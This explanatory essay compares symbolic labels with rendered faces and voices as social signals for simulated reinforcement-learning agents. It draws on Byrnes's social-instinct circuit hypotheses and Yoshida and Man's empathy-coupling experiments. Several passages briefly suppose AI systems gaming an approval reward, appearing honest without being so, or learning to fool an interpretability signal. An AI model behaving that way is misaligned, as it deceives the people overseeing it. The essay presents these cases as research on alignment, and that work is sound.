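# Symbolic features or rendered faces and voices: how to encode social signals for simulated agents

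## What are symbolic and rendered social signals, and why compare them?

Simulated agents are computer programs that act inside an artificial world, such as a video game or a physics simulator, and usually learn from what happens there. When an agent shares that world with other agents or simulated people, its designers have to decide how it finds out what they are looking at or feeling. A symbolic encoding gives the agent this information directly as a number or label, such as a gaze direction or the word "happy". A rendered encoding gives the agent an image of a face or the sound of a voice, and the agent has to work out the gaze or mood itself.

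The choice matters most to researchers who want to test a social instinct, meaning a built-in tendency to care how others feel or what they think of you. Labels are easy to implement, and they let the researcher know exactly what information the agent had. But it is unclear how much researchers can learn from an agent that receives other people's feelings as numbers about one that would have to read them from a face.

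### A caregiver smiles

Suppose a learning agent is moving blocks around a simulated room. A caregiver, a simulated adult with scripted behaviour, turns to the agent and smiles.

In the symbolic version, the agent receives 11 numbers. Three give the direction of the caregiver's gaze as a vector with rightward, upward and forward components. Seven represent the possible expressions: neutral, happy, sad, angry, afraid, surprised and disgusted. The number for the current expression is 1 and the others are 0. The last number is an emotion score from −1 (miserable) to +1 (delighted). As the caregiver turns and smiles, the gaze vector changes, the 1 moves from "neutral" to "happy", and the emotion score rises from about 0 to perhaps 0.8.

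In the rendered version, the agent gets a picture from a virtual camera placed where its eyes would be. Even a tiny colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, because each of its 4,096 pixels has three colour values. If the caregiver also speaks, a tenth of a second of sound at 16 kHz (16,000 measurements a second) adds 1,600 more. The total for a single moment is 13,888 numbers, over 1,200 times as many as in the symbolic version, and no single number records whether the caregiver is smiling. If the face fills a third of the picture's width, the mouth is seven or eight pixels across. Those pixels also change when the caregiver steps back, the lamp dims, or a different adult walks in.

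In both versions, the simulator stores the caregiver's gaze and expression as variables, since it needs them to draw the face. Machine-learning researchers use the term privileged information for facts like these, which a program can read from the simulator's internal state but an agent with ordinary senses could not read directly. The symbolic encoding gives the agent these variables, while the rendered encoding gives it only the images and sounds generated from them.

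### Reward, training and the approving look

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, which includes either the 11 numbers or the image and sound, plus whatever else it can sense. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action. A reward function, which the programmer writes, then scores what happened with a number. Training repeats this loop many times while a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The algorithm normally counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, so an agent can learn to take an unrewarding action now if it leads to reward later.

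The reward function is a small piece of code that strongly affects what a program learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a fellow at Astera, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. It gets better at winning if the programmer gives it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but swapping the signs makes it get better at losing instead.

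For the caregiver scene, take a reward function that pays 1 whenever the caregiver's gaze falls on the agent and the caregiver is smiling, and 0 otherwise. Call it the approving-look reward. Written out:

r = 1 if g · d ≥ cos θ and expression = "happy"; otherwise r = 0

Here g is the direction of the caregiver's gaze, d is the direction from the caregiver's eyes to the agent (both vectors of length 1), and θ is the largest angle between them that still counts as looking at the agent. With θ at 5 degrees, a caregiver two metres away has to look within about 17 centimetres of the agent. The simulator has both positions, so it can check the condition in a line or two of code, even when the policy receives only pixels. A designer can therefore choose the encoding separately for the observation and for the reward.

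The approving-look reward is a crude version of what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes this as a human drive that makes us feel good when another person seems to feel good, and bad when they seem to feel bad. The drive is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other. The crude version doesn't penalize the agent for a frown, and it rewards a forced smile as much as a real one. It also counts every onlooker equally, whereas on Byrnes's account people react more strongly to a boss's feelings than to a neighbour's, because more seems to be at stake.

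### Why test social instincts in a simulation?

The motive comes mainly from AI safety. Byrnes studies a hypothetical future "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that learns by roughly the same algorithms as the human brain. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes a scenario in which a group already has such a system in the laboratory, the system pursues its reward with callous indifference to people, and the group asks Byrnes what reward function to write instead. Nobody knows the answer. But humans also have something like a reward function (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good), and it sometimes leads them to feel compassion and follow norms. So one approach is to find out how that part of the human reward function works and adapt it.

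Byrnes wants to borrow two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward does the same for how the friend feels about us, and Byrnes thinks it grows into pride, a self-image and some respect for other people's preferences. He doubts that sympathy would be enough, because a very powerful system that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would counteract this. He would leave out the versions of these drives that people apply to their enemies, such as enjoying their suffering.

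How these drives work in the brain is still a hypothesis. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024; third preprint version, May 2026) expresses confidence that humans have innate detectors for faces and voices, and that learned concepts can come to trigger the same reactions. It calls its specific circuits for compassion and the wish for approval speculative and "oversimplified at best". Other writers have expressed some support for the broader framework, in which a mostly hardwired part of the brain sets the goals for a part that learns, for instance in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Their support adds no evidence for the social circuits.

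Even a correct circuit would not determine how an AGI turns out. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that suitable innate drives plus suitable life experience should produce prosocial goals, and argues that neither is enough alone. A wolf or chimpanzee raised lovingly in a human family, for example, does not end up behaving like a human child. An AGI would lack a human body and upbringing, so its designers could not assume that human drives would have the same effects as in people, and would need to understand how drives and experience combine.

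A simulation is one place to watch that happen on a small scale, and it is fast. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system might run at 1,000 times human speed and get through 20 years of experience in a week. If its upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation with a person, those conversations alone would take about 30 weeks around the clock, or less if several copies of the system could talk to different people at once. A simulated caregiver can run as fast as the hardware allows. Byrnes expects such sandbox testing to supply extra evidence of safety but doubts that it would be sufficient, even together with tools for inspecting what the system has learned.

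Jacob Cannell is much keener, and argues in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that AGI is too dangerous to test anywhere except in simulation, where engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons. Cannell proposes raising societies of agents in closed simulated worlds, or "simboxes", where they must cooperate and compete to survive while human judges outside score how altruistic they are. The agents never learn that anyone is judging them, so they cannot learn to please the judges. In the most elaborate tests, one agent would win enough power to make a final choice between bringing all the others back to life and empowering them at the cost of its own life, or ruling permanently at their expense.

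Cannell's agents start with a selfish drive toward empowerment, roughly keeping many options open, rather than with Byrnes's two drives. They are supposed to shift during development toward empowering others. Cannell expects them to learn what others want mostly as a by-product of predicting the agents they live among, which they have to do anyway. He thinks the hard part is connecting that knowledge to the agent's own goals.

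In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes finds the plan very similar to his own. They differ on this point largely in degree, since Byrnes expects something like 30 separate innate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about 5. Cannell replied that working out, testing and improving such mechanisms in simulated sandboxes is much of the research project.

Cannell's essay offers some support for both symbolic and rendered signals. He holds that the exact physics of a simbox matters little, and that the simplest useful one could be a text adventure run by a language model, followed by something like Minecraft and, at the far end, something like *The Matrix*. In the text adventure, a smile would be a sentence ("the caregiver smiles at you"), which is close to a label. But he also writes that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality. He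 finds this reassuring, since such an agent would have no reason to take our world for the real one. It seems more like a problem for someone testing a social instinct, because an instinct tied to cartoon smiles might not respond to human ones.

### Between a label and a face

Labels and realistic faces are the ends of a range, and a designer can stop at several points along it. Here is the caregiver's smile at five of them, with invented numbers:

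| Encoding | What reaches the agent | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label | "happy" = 1, every time | Nothing about the face |
| Noisy or hidden label | The right label nine times in ten, or none while the caregiver's back is turned | Whether to believe the label, and what the mood is when there is no label |
| Facial-muscle codes | Cheeks raised 0.6, lip corners pulled 0.8 | Which movements go with which mood |
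| Simple drawn face | A circle with two dots and an upturned curve | Where the face is and which way the mouth bends |
| Realistic face and voice | A moving, lit face and a stretch of sound | Gaze and mood, whatever the light, angle, distance or person |

The muscle codes come from psychology. The best-known set, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's Facial Action Coding System, describes how parts of the face move, but not what the movements mean. A polite smile and a delighted one can get different codes even when both would be labeled "happy".

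The five do not fall in a simple order of difficulty. A drawn face takes up as many pixels as a realistic one, but if its mouth only ever takes two shapes, a network can tell them apart from a few pixels. A label that is wrong one time in ten requires no perceptual skill, yet it leaves the agent less sure of the caregiver's mood than the drawing would. Drawn faces may also work better than their simplicity suggests. Byrnes cites some evidence that the innate face detector in the human brainstem responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which two dots and a mouth would provide.

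Designers can mix encodings too. In *Two paths forward* Byrnes floats the idea of showing an AGI ordinary videos that people have tagged by hand, and paying it a reward when it attends to a character who is happy. The observation there is as rich as a camera can make it, while the reward comes from a label. (Byrnes concedes that the idea sounds stupid.)

### Two worries about labels

Labels may make a social drive trivial to satisfy. Suppose the script has the caregiver look up and smile whenever the agent comes within a metre. An agent that receives the 11 numbers may soon learn that standing close sets "happy" to 1, and then stay there. It would collect the full reward for approving looks while learning nothing else about the caregiver.

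It is less clear that pixels would help, since the same spot in the room also produces the smiling picture. Part of the problem seems to be the reward itself. In his piece on reward functions, Byrnes points out that penalizing lying is in practice the same as penalizing getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that are detected. He has a similar worry about Approval Reward in an AGI that deals with real people, where seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest because it directly affects how the other person reacts.

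The other worry, which is central to both proposals, is that labels let the agent skip perceptual learning. In Byrnes's account, everything a brain learns is stored as unlabelled patterns, and an innate circuit somehow has to respond to the one that means "she is pleased with me". Cannell's problem of connecting learned knowledge of others to an agent's own goals is much the same. A programmer who passes the agent "happy" = 1 has labelled the pattern in advance. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes considers hand-crafting emotion concepts for an AGI and guesses that the approach is "kinda incoherent". He argues that listing the emotions is easy, but the system has to learn how each one relates to sights, sounds and situations, which is the hard part.

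A test with labels can still be useful if a researcher only wants to know whether the approving-look reward makes an agent helpful or merely clingy, assuming it can recognise a smile. Giving the agent the smile as a number is a sensible way to find out, and it saves a good deal of computing. But even if the agent turned out to be helpful, we still wouldn't know whether the same reward could learn to respond to smiles in an agent that had to start from pixels.

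## Which part of the agent receives the signal?

With the approving-look reward, the policy could get pixels while the reward code read the caregiver's expression straight from the simulator, so the encoding for each was a separate choice. A learning agent has other parts too, and any of them can receive the label. Two experiments that both "use labels" may therefore leave the agent with very different things to learn.

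### Five places to put a smile

The policy's observation is the obvious place. An agent that receives "happy" = 1 can act on the smile without learning to see it.

The label can also go to the instinct circuit, the fixed rule that turns social signals into reward. If the policy still gets only pixels, it has to learn which pictures and actions come before a reward, but no reward results from misclassifying a grimace as a smile.

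Some agents also have a learned predictor, which learns when an innate reaction is due. It is trained to reproduce a value called the teaching signal. If the simulator supplies the caregiver's true mood as that value, the predictor becomes an ordinary smile classifier, trained on pixels with perfect labels.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm strengthens actions that turn out better than the estimate. Designers can often discard the critic after training, so they can give it labels that the finished agent won't have. But in *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that agents that plan ahead generally use the critic to evaluate each plan. Such an agent would still need its critic after training, and if the critic depended on a number for the caregiver's mood, the agent would still need that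 number too.

Finally, the label can go only to the experimenter's log. The experimenter can then compare the caregiver's actual mood with what the agent did.

| Where the label goes | What it makes easy | What the agent still has to learn | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's observation | Acting on a mood or gaze from the start | What to do about it | Whether the agent could recognise the mood itself |
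| Instinct circuit's input | Rewarding exactly the intended moments | Which sights and actions lead to reward | How an innate rule could pick out those moments without a simulator |
| Teaching signal | Training a good smile recogniser | How pixels relate to moods | Where a brain would get the right answers |
| Value estimator, in training only | Judging during training how well things are going | How to act on its own senses | How hard the task would have been without help |
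| Experimenter's log | Checking the agent's mistakes | Everything | Nothing, unless the researcher also uses the log to choose which agents to keep |

The exception in the last row is easy to overlook. If a researcher trains fifty agents and reports the one that best matches the log, the labels affect the result even though no agent received them.

### Why a brain can't use the label

A label in the instinct circuit skips the question Byrnes most wants to answer, though it may be a harmless convenience for an engineer. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) starts out random and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) is specified by the genome and contains the innate drives. The unlabelled patterns are in the Learning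 Subsystem, and the 2024 text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* compares them to a huge number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

Some of those patterns have to set off innate reactions. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in March 2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. The remark stings, but the genome can't have wired the neurons for that thought to the reaction, because you learned about Rita, politics and insinuation after you were born. A learning algorithm could find the connection, but only if it got feedback on when it had the right answer. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

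He acknowledges that one could avoid the problem by rejecting his premise that the brain learns its concepts from scratch. If people were born with a concept of an insult or a smile, the genome could connect it directly to a drive. He doesn't think people are born with such concepts, and much of the case against labels depends on his being right.

He uses goslings to practise on a simpler version. In his sketch, a crude image processor in the gosling's brain fires when something roughly mother-like comes into view 13 to 16 hours after hatching. It sends a teaching signal to a learned predictor, in effect telling it that whatever the gosling is seeing now should score high for "mommy". After those hours the error signal stays at zero, so the predictor stops changing. Its output runs along a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem, which can reward the gosling for staying close. The detector is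 so undiscerning that a boot or a box will do. (Byrnes says that he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know whether this is correct.)

A simulator could replace that detector with a label for "mother". The simulated gosling would still have to learn what its mother looked like, but it would never follow the wrong object, such as a boot.

### From a face to a reward

Byrnes's circuit for compassion and approval is longer, and it is a hypothesis. He rates his confidence as "rock-solid" for the detectors and learned predictors, "pretty good" for the steps that involve attention and reading out feelings, and speculative for the final reward circuits. He rewrote the middle steps in May 2026 but did not update these ratings.

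According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, social signals first reach detectors in the brainstem, which are fixed routines that respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. In vision, they pick up simple arrangements of blobs and motion, and they produce both false positives and false negatives. Byrnes believes these detectors exist because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else, as when they mate, herd or raise young. The 2024 text also proposed an innate detector for receiving eye contact. The 2026 revision drops the passage about this detector but keeps the claim that eye contact automatically raises arousal.

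Any of these detectors can switch on what Byrnes calls the "social attention reflex". He used to call it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species), but renamed it in April 2026 because he had come to think of it as fast and involuntary, like a startle. He guesses that it is in the hypothalamus.

Learned predictors then extend the reflex to people who aren't there. Byrnes gives the example of a person who gets jittery at the sight of a spider. A predictor learns which concepts go with that reaction, and its predictions can then help trigger the reaction, so hearing "there's a spider behind you" can make the person jittery too. In the same way, thinking about an absent friend can trigger the social reflex.

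*Reward Function Design* explains why a predictor has to feed into the reward. Suppose the brain penalised only visible spiders. You could close your eyes and feel better, and you would eventually learn that a spider you can't see is harmless. With a predictor feeding into the reward, the unseen spider still carries a penalty, so you keep avoiding it. A friend's suffering can hurt from a distance for the same reason.

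The next step finds which learned concepts stand for feelings, and here the brain can check its answers against its own body. One predictor takes the person's concepts of bodily feelings as input and is trained on the person's actual state, such as pleasure. It learns only while the person is paying attention to that state. Someone reading about a furious hero may be thinking of rage while feeling mildly annoyed at most, and learning then would confuse the two. Byrnes calls this predictor an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own body). He compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find where the network represents something.

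Now Zoe walks in, looking stressed. The social reflex briefly shifts attention from one's own body to her. The concepts of feelings no longer have to match what one feels, so they settle on whatever fits one's thoughts about Zoe. The concept of stress becomes active, and the finder responds as it would to one's own stress. A gate lets the finder's output through only during the reflex, so the Steering Subsystem can treat it as information about somebody else. The whole process takes a fraction of a second.

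In a reply to a reader of the post, Byrnes explains how a smile could produce a reward even though no part of this circuit innately recognises one. People form a concept of pleasure from their own feelings and learn that it goes with smiling, for instance by noticing themselves smile. When they later see someone else smile, the concept of smiling weakly activates the concept of pleasure, which weakly activates the finder.

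The last step turns the result into Sympathy Reward and flips the signs if Zoe counts as an enemy. Arousal scales the reaction up when more seems to be at stake.

Byrnes explains the wish for approval without a separate approval detector. When Zoe is talking to you or staring at you, the social reflex may fire once a second or more, and she is probably thinking about you. A circuit that rewards you for her pleasure will therefore reward you most often when she is pleased with *you*. The approving-look reward hard-codes this link through its condition on gaze, so it can't test whether a wish for approval would emerge without that condition.

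### Does empathy need a special circuit?

Others think much of this machinery is unnecessary. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that mammals respond to others' emotions as if they were their own because of how mammalian minds are built, and that this response didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" aren't especially similar situations, and that brains regularly attach different feelings to situations that have something in common.

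The two views differ on what continued learning should do. Byrnes agrees that watching someone get punched in the stomach would at first make you cringe a little, because the thought overlaps with the thought of being punched yourself. But since no punch lands on you, an ordinary predictor would treat the cringe as a mistake and gradually unlearn it, so his circuit stops the finder from learning at such moments. A simulation could test this by training the same agent with and without this pause in learning. If the agent kept responding to the caregiver's feelings without the pause, that part of the circuit would look unnecessary.

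### The circuit as pseudocode

Byrnes has said that a good answer would look like "legible pseudocode" that also fits behaviour, evolution and neuroscience. The simplified pseudocode below covers the agent and caregiver, with a comment wherever the simulator could supply a label.

```
several times a second:

  person_cue = face(image) or voice(sound) or eye_contact(image)
      # LABEL instead: "caregiver in view", "looking at agent"

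  concepts = world_model(image, sound)
      # LABEL as an extra input: "happy" = 1

  reflex = person_cue or person_predictor(concepts)
      # LABEL instead of the prediction: "caregiver in the building"

  teach person_predictor to match person_cue
  (except while the circuit is relying on its prediction)
      # LABEL as the target: "caregiver in view"

  if reflex: attending_to_body = no

  feelings = feeling_concepts(concepts, own_body if attending_to_body)
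      # LABEL instead: the caregiver's emotion

  if attending_to_body:
      teach feeling_finder(feelings) to match own_pleasure
      # LABEL as the target: the caregiver's emotion score

  their_pleasure = feeling_finder(feelings) if reflex, otherwise 0
      # LABEL instead: the caregiver's emotion score

  reward = friend * arousal * their_pleasure
      # LABELS for friend and arousal: +1 and 0.5
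```

The variable `own_pleasure` describes the agent's own state, which the agent can legitimately sense, so it isn't privileged information even though it resembles it. The designer still has to invent something for it to track, such as the agent's battery charge.

### Which labels leave something to test?

Using labels for the detectors does little harm, because the hypothesis needs something to fire when a person is present but doesn't depend on how a face detector works. An exact label would be more reliable than anything in a brainstem, so the designer might want it to miss some people and occasionally fire at a doll. Byrnes suggests that someone who barely reacts to people in the distance, but reliably reacts to eye contact, will end up with a strong wish for approval relative to their compassion. Labels make this idea easy to try out in a simulation, because a researcher could change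 how often each one fires and see which drive grows.

The eye-contact label should be a single yes or no, because a full gaze vector would give the circuit more information than Byrnes's hypothesis allows. In his account, the Steering Subsystem can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because it has no concept of a saxophone. It can respond only to a small set of innate signals, such as arousal or body temperature.

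Fixed values for `friend` and `arousal` seem fine too, at least at first. Byrnes leaves the calculation of friendship to other instincts and suggests that an AI's designers could keep the value positive.

The prediction that extends the reflex to absent people is harder to replace with a label, because the simulator tracks where the caregiver is but not whether the agent is thinking about her. A "caregiver in view" label would switch off when she left the room, and a "caregiver in the building" label would stay on while the agent was busy with its blocks. Neither label would indicate when the agent is thinking about her, which is what the predictor is supposed to learn.

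Using the caregiver's mood to train the finder assumes that the hardest step is already solved. The agent might become excellent at reading smiles from pixels, but it would be learning from Zoe's actual feelings, which a brain has no direct access to. Sending the mood directly to `their_pleasure` removes even the need to learn to read her expressions.

Where the signal goes also changes what the reward responds to. *Reward Function Design* uses the term "behaviorist" for reward functions that depend only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. Byrnes thinks human social drives also depend on what a person believes. For example, you can feel pleased when you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. Suppose the caregiver smiles behind the agent's back. With the label, the agent gets the reward immediately, without knowing why. In Byrnes's circuit, the agent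 gets it only on coming to believe that she is pleased, even if that belief is wrong. A test could deliberately include such misunderstandings.

Including "happy" = 1 among the agent's *inputs* does much less damage than putting the same label in the reward code. The label solves the perceptual problem, but to the agent it is just another number, and the circuit still has to learn that this number is related to pleasure. A researcher could therefore test the read-out with numbers instead of rendered faces, provided that the label never reaches the finder or the reward. The agent's own happiness and the caregiver's would need separate codes, because a shared code would build in the overlap that the agent is supposed to learn.

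Such an agent would also need some way to learn what "happy" goes with. People can notice themselves smiling, but a simulated agent may not have a face. If the caregiver always smiles while handing over a fresh battery, the agent will learn that her smile means something good is about to happen to the agent itself. Byrnes separates this kind of prediction from predictions about the other person's feelings, using a version of Zoe who is a tyrannical boss. One predictor learns that meetings with her are stressful for you, and another responds to whether she seems stressed herself. In a simulation, the caregiver would sometimes have to be happy while the agent's battery ran flat, so that the two predictions could be told apart.

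One argument for giving the circuit the caregiver's expression is that people might innately decode faces, including very brief "microexpressions". The reader who prompted Byrnes's explanation of smiling suggested this, but Byrnes thinks it is probably wrong, or at least not the main explanation. He notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that people would surely notice microexpressions if they set off strong innate reactions, as they notice spiders and sudden noises.

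Byrnes's second argument works better against microexpressions than against broad smiles, which people notice all the time. Blind people could also rely on innate responses to laughter or crying. Byrnes allows that rats might find another rat's happy squeak directly rewarding. For an animal like that, a "happy" label in the instinct circuit would be a reasonable stand-in for a real detector, and the experiment would test a simpler hypothesis than his.

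### Three ways to ground emotions in an AI

Byrnes faces much the same choice when he considers what to build. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) lists three ways to give a brain-like AI emotion concepts that its reward function can use.

The biomimetic approach copies the human circuit. The AI has human-like emotions, forms concepts of them, and uses a concept finder to connect those concepts to innate signals. This could make unpleasant emotions hard to leave out. An AI that never felt spite might not recognise it in others, so Byrnes wonders whether the designers would have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

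In the interpretability-based approach, the AI watches many people, for example on YouTube, and forms concepts that help it predict their behavior. The programmers then search the trained system for concepts that correspond to emotions, and label them. These labels differ from a simulator's because the AI has already learned how the concepts relate to faces, voices and situations.

In the hand-built approach, programmers write the emotion concepts themselves. Byrnes calls this "evolved modularity", after the view, which he rejects, that the genome does the same for humans. He finds this approach "kinda incoherent" because listing the emotions leaves the hard part undone. A simulator that passes its "happy" variable to the reward function has the same weakness. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed working model of human emotions, which nobody has.

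Byrnes tentatively leans toward interpretability, but sees a dilemma in it. If the programmers keep updating the AI's reactions from new labels, the AI may reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what anyone intended. If they stop, the old labels may lose their meaning as the AI's understanding changes. He finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but would mostly keep updating if forced to choose.

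A standard objection to rewarding a system based on what it appears to be thinking is that it might learn to think in ways that set off the "she is happy" signal when she isn't. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that such training "optimizes against interpretability". Byrnes argues that people don't constantly fool themselves this way because they learn beliefs by predicting what will happen and can't adopt whichever belief feels best, though motivated reasoning is a partial exception. This suggests that designers of simulated agents should train the world model only on prediction, so that reward can't reshape the concepts the finder reads.

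Byrnes thinks the detectors are a much easier problem. He expects conventional machine-learning classifiers to work in place of the brainstem's face and voice routines, and is sure that good enough detectors for human speech already exist. He would tune them to respond only to people, although the human versions also seem to respond to charismatic animals. He adds that designers could even use video classifiers to control whose approval the AI wants.

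The only plausible plan he can think of for the remaining steps is to copy the human arrangement, so that noticing a person leads the AI to think about that person's feelings. Watching YouTube could then produce Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would need live conversation, in which people can react to the AI itself.

A classifier would be a good compromise for the simulated caregiver as well. A designer could train a face detector on the simulator's labels, freeze it, and run it on the rendered images. The detector would sometimes respond to a portrait, as a brainstem might. The agent would still have to work out what the caregiver was feeling.

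## What have agents done when given a partner's state as numbers?

Several researchers have built agents that receive a partner's condition, usually hunger, as a number. Hunger is simpler than a mood, but the experiments allow a direct comparison between two ways of using the number. An agent that only observes its partner receives the number as another input to its policy. Coupling feeds the number into the agent's own internal state or drive, so the partner's hunger lowers the agent's reward. In the caregiver scene, an observing agent would detect that she was unhappy, and a coupled agent would also lose reward because of it.

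### Sharing food through a mesh

Capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh sometimes share food when only one of them can reach it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulates this situation with two agents. The Possessor always has food, while the Partner has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until that agent eats. The Possessor can choose EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

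The reward comes from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature within a safe range. A quantity called the drive, D, measures how far the body is from its preferred state, and the agent earns reward when the drive falls:

r = β(D now − D at the next step)

The constant β sets the scale. In this world the drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low, so a hungry agent that eats gets a reward of about 2.9 times β.

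Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

| Version | Policy receives the Partner's energy | Partner's energy affects the Possessor's drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Observe ("cognitive empathy") | Yes | No |
| Couple ("affective empathy") | No | Yes |
| Both ("full empathy") | Yes | Yes |

In the two coupled versions, the Possessor's drive includes the Partner's at half weight:

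D = D of the Possessor + 0.5 × D of the Partner

The coupling term determines whether the Possessor passes food when its own energy is High and the Partner's is Low. Passing carries a 10% risk that the Possessor will go hungry, which lowers its expected return by about 0.29 (leaving out β). Without coupling, it gains nothing by passing, so it does better to eat, even though it isn't hungry and even if it can see the Partner's energy level. With coupling, ending the Partner's hunger is worth about 1.47 to the Possessor, so passing is clearly better. If only the immediate reward counted, any coupling weight above 0.1 would be enough to make passing the better choice.

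Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a network with some memory. Without coupling, Possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the Partner, and their episodes stayed short. With either form of coupling, Possessors learned to keep both agents alive.

Observation did make a difference once the Possessor was coupled. With coupling alone, the Possessor couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food very often and gave the Partner more than it needed. With both coupling and observation, it was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was Low.

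### Fetching food and rescuing a partner

Helping takes more work in the next world, a row of five positions with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. The Possessor must fetch each piece of food, then either eat it or carry it to the Partner. Energy is now a continuous number that falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The best value is zero and the drive is the square of the energy, so overeating is penalized too. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

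A Partner that starts at zero and never eats would last about 333 steps. One meal makes up for about 33 steps, and a delivery takes about ten steps including the walk back, so the Possessor has plenty of time to feed itself and the Partner.

In the third world, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can gather, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. Each agent also has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it immobile. Since energy falls by 0.001 per step, the partner then has about 300 steps to bring it food before the episode ends.

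In both worlds, agents learned to help only when they were coupled. In one recorded run on the field, a coupled agent picked up food and took it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

The field is the most interesting test of observation, because even a selfish agent there has a reason to keep its partner alive, since it may later need rescuing itself. But the training settings gave that reason almost no weight. Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. An accident hits a given agent only about once in 2,000 steps. An agent that valued the distant future more might have learned to help without any coupling, just to keep a potential rescuer alive.

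### Reading another agent's expression

In all of these experiments, the simulator supplied the Partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man (2024) named this reliance on the true value as something to improve in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the work without a decoder. The 2025 paper adds an experiment in which the Possessor has to work out the Partner's energy from an "expression".

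The expression is a list of five numbers. A small neural network with random, fixed weights computes them from an agent's energy, and both agents use the same network. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to recover the energy from the expression. It then runs the Partner's expression through the decoder to estimate the Partner's energy. The estimate goes into the coupled drive, again at half weight.

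The decoder is similar to a simple version of the read-out in Byrnes's circuit. It trains only on the Possessor's own states, so the experiment builds in the pause in learning that Byrnes thinks the brain needs.

Yoshida and Man also varied what the policy could observe. Some Possessors received the Partner's raw expression and others received the decoded energy. As a comparison, some had a decoder that kept its random starting weights and never learned anything. In the five-position world, both agents survived for this many steps on average, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs:

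| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observe, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observe, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Couple | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Both, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The observing agents lasted about as long as an unfed Partner takes to starve. With a trained decoder, the coupled agents kept the pair alive at least six times as long. It made little difference whether the policy also received the raw expression or the decoded energy.

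Surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that coupled agents with an untrained decoder still kept their Partners alive much longer than the observing agents did. Training clearly helped the agents that had both coupling and observation. Its benefit is less certain for agents with coupling alone, because the intervals overlap a good deal.

Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and call for more experiments. They saw nothing similar in the first food-sharing world, and suggest that the continuous energy values may be responsible. Possibly, a random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy. If the output happens to move away from zero as the Partner starves, the Possessor's drive rises, and feeding the Partner lowers it. With other random weights, the drive might be lowest when the Partner is near death. That would fit the very wide spread between runs, though nobody seems to have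 checked it.

### Between a number and a face

The five-number expression lies between a symbolic and a rendered encoding. The Possessor has to decode the Partner's energy from it without labels that give the right answer, but this is much easier than reading a face. As energy goes from −1 to 1, the five numbers trace a single bent line, and the decoder only has to learn which energy belongs to each point on it. Nothing else affects the numbers. The Partner never turns away or stands behind a box, the light never changes, and the same energy always produces the same expression.

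The agents also share one mapping from energy to expression, so a decoder that works for the Possessor works equally well for the Partner. Yoshida and Man justify this by pointing out that animals of the same species express emotions through similar mechanisms. But the agents' mapping is identical, not just similar, whereas two equally tired people can look quite different, and some people look tired all the time.

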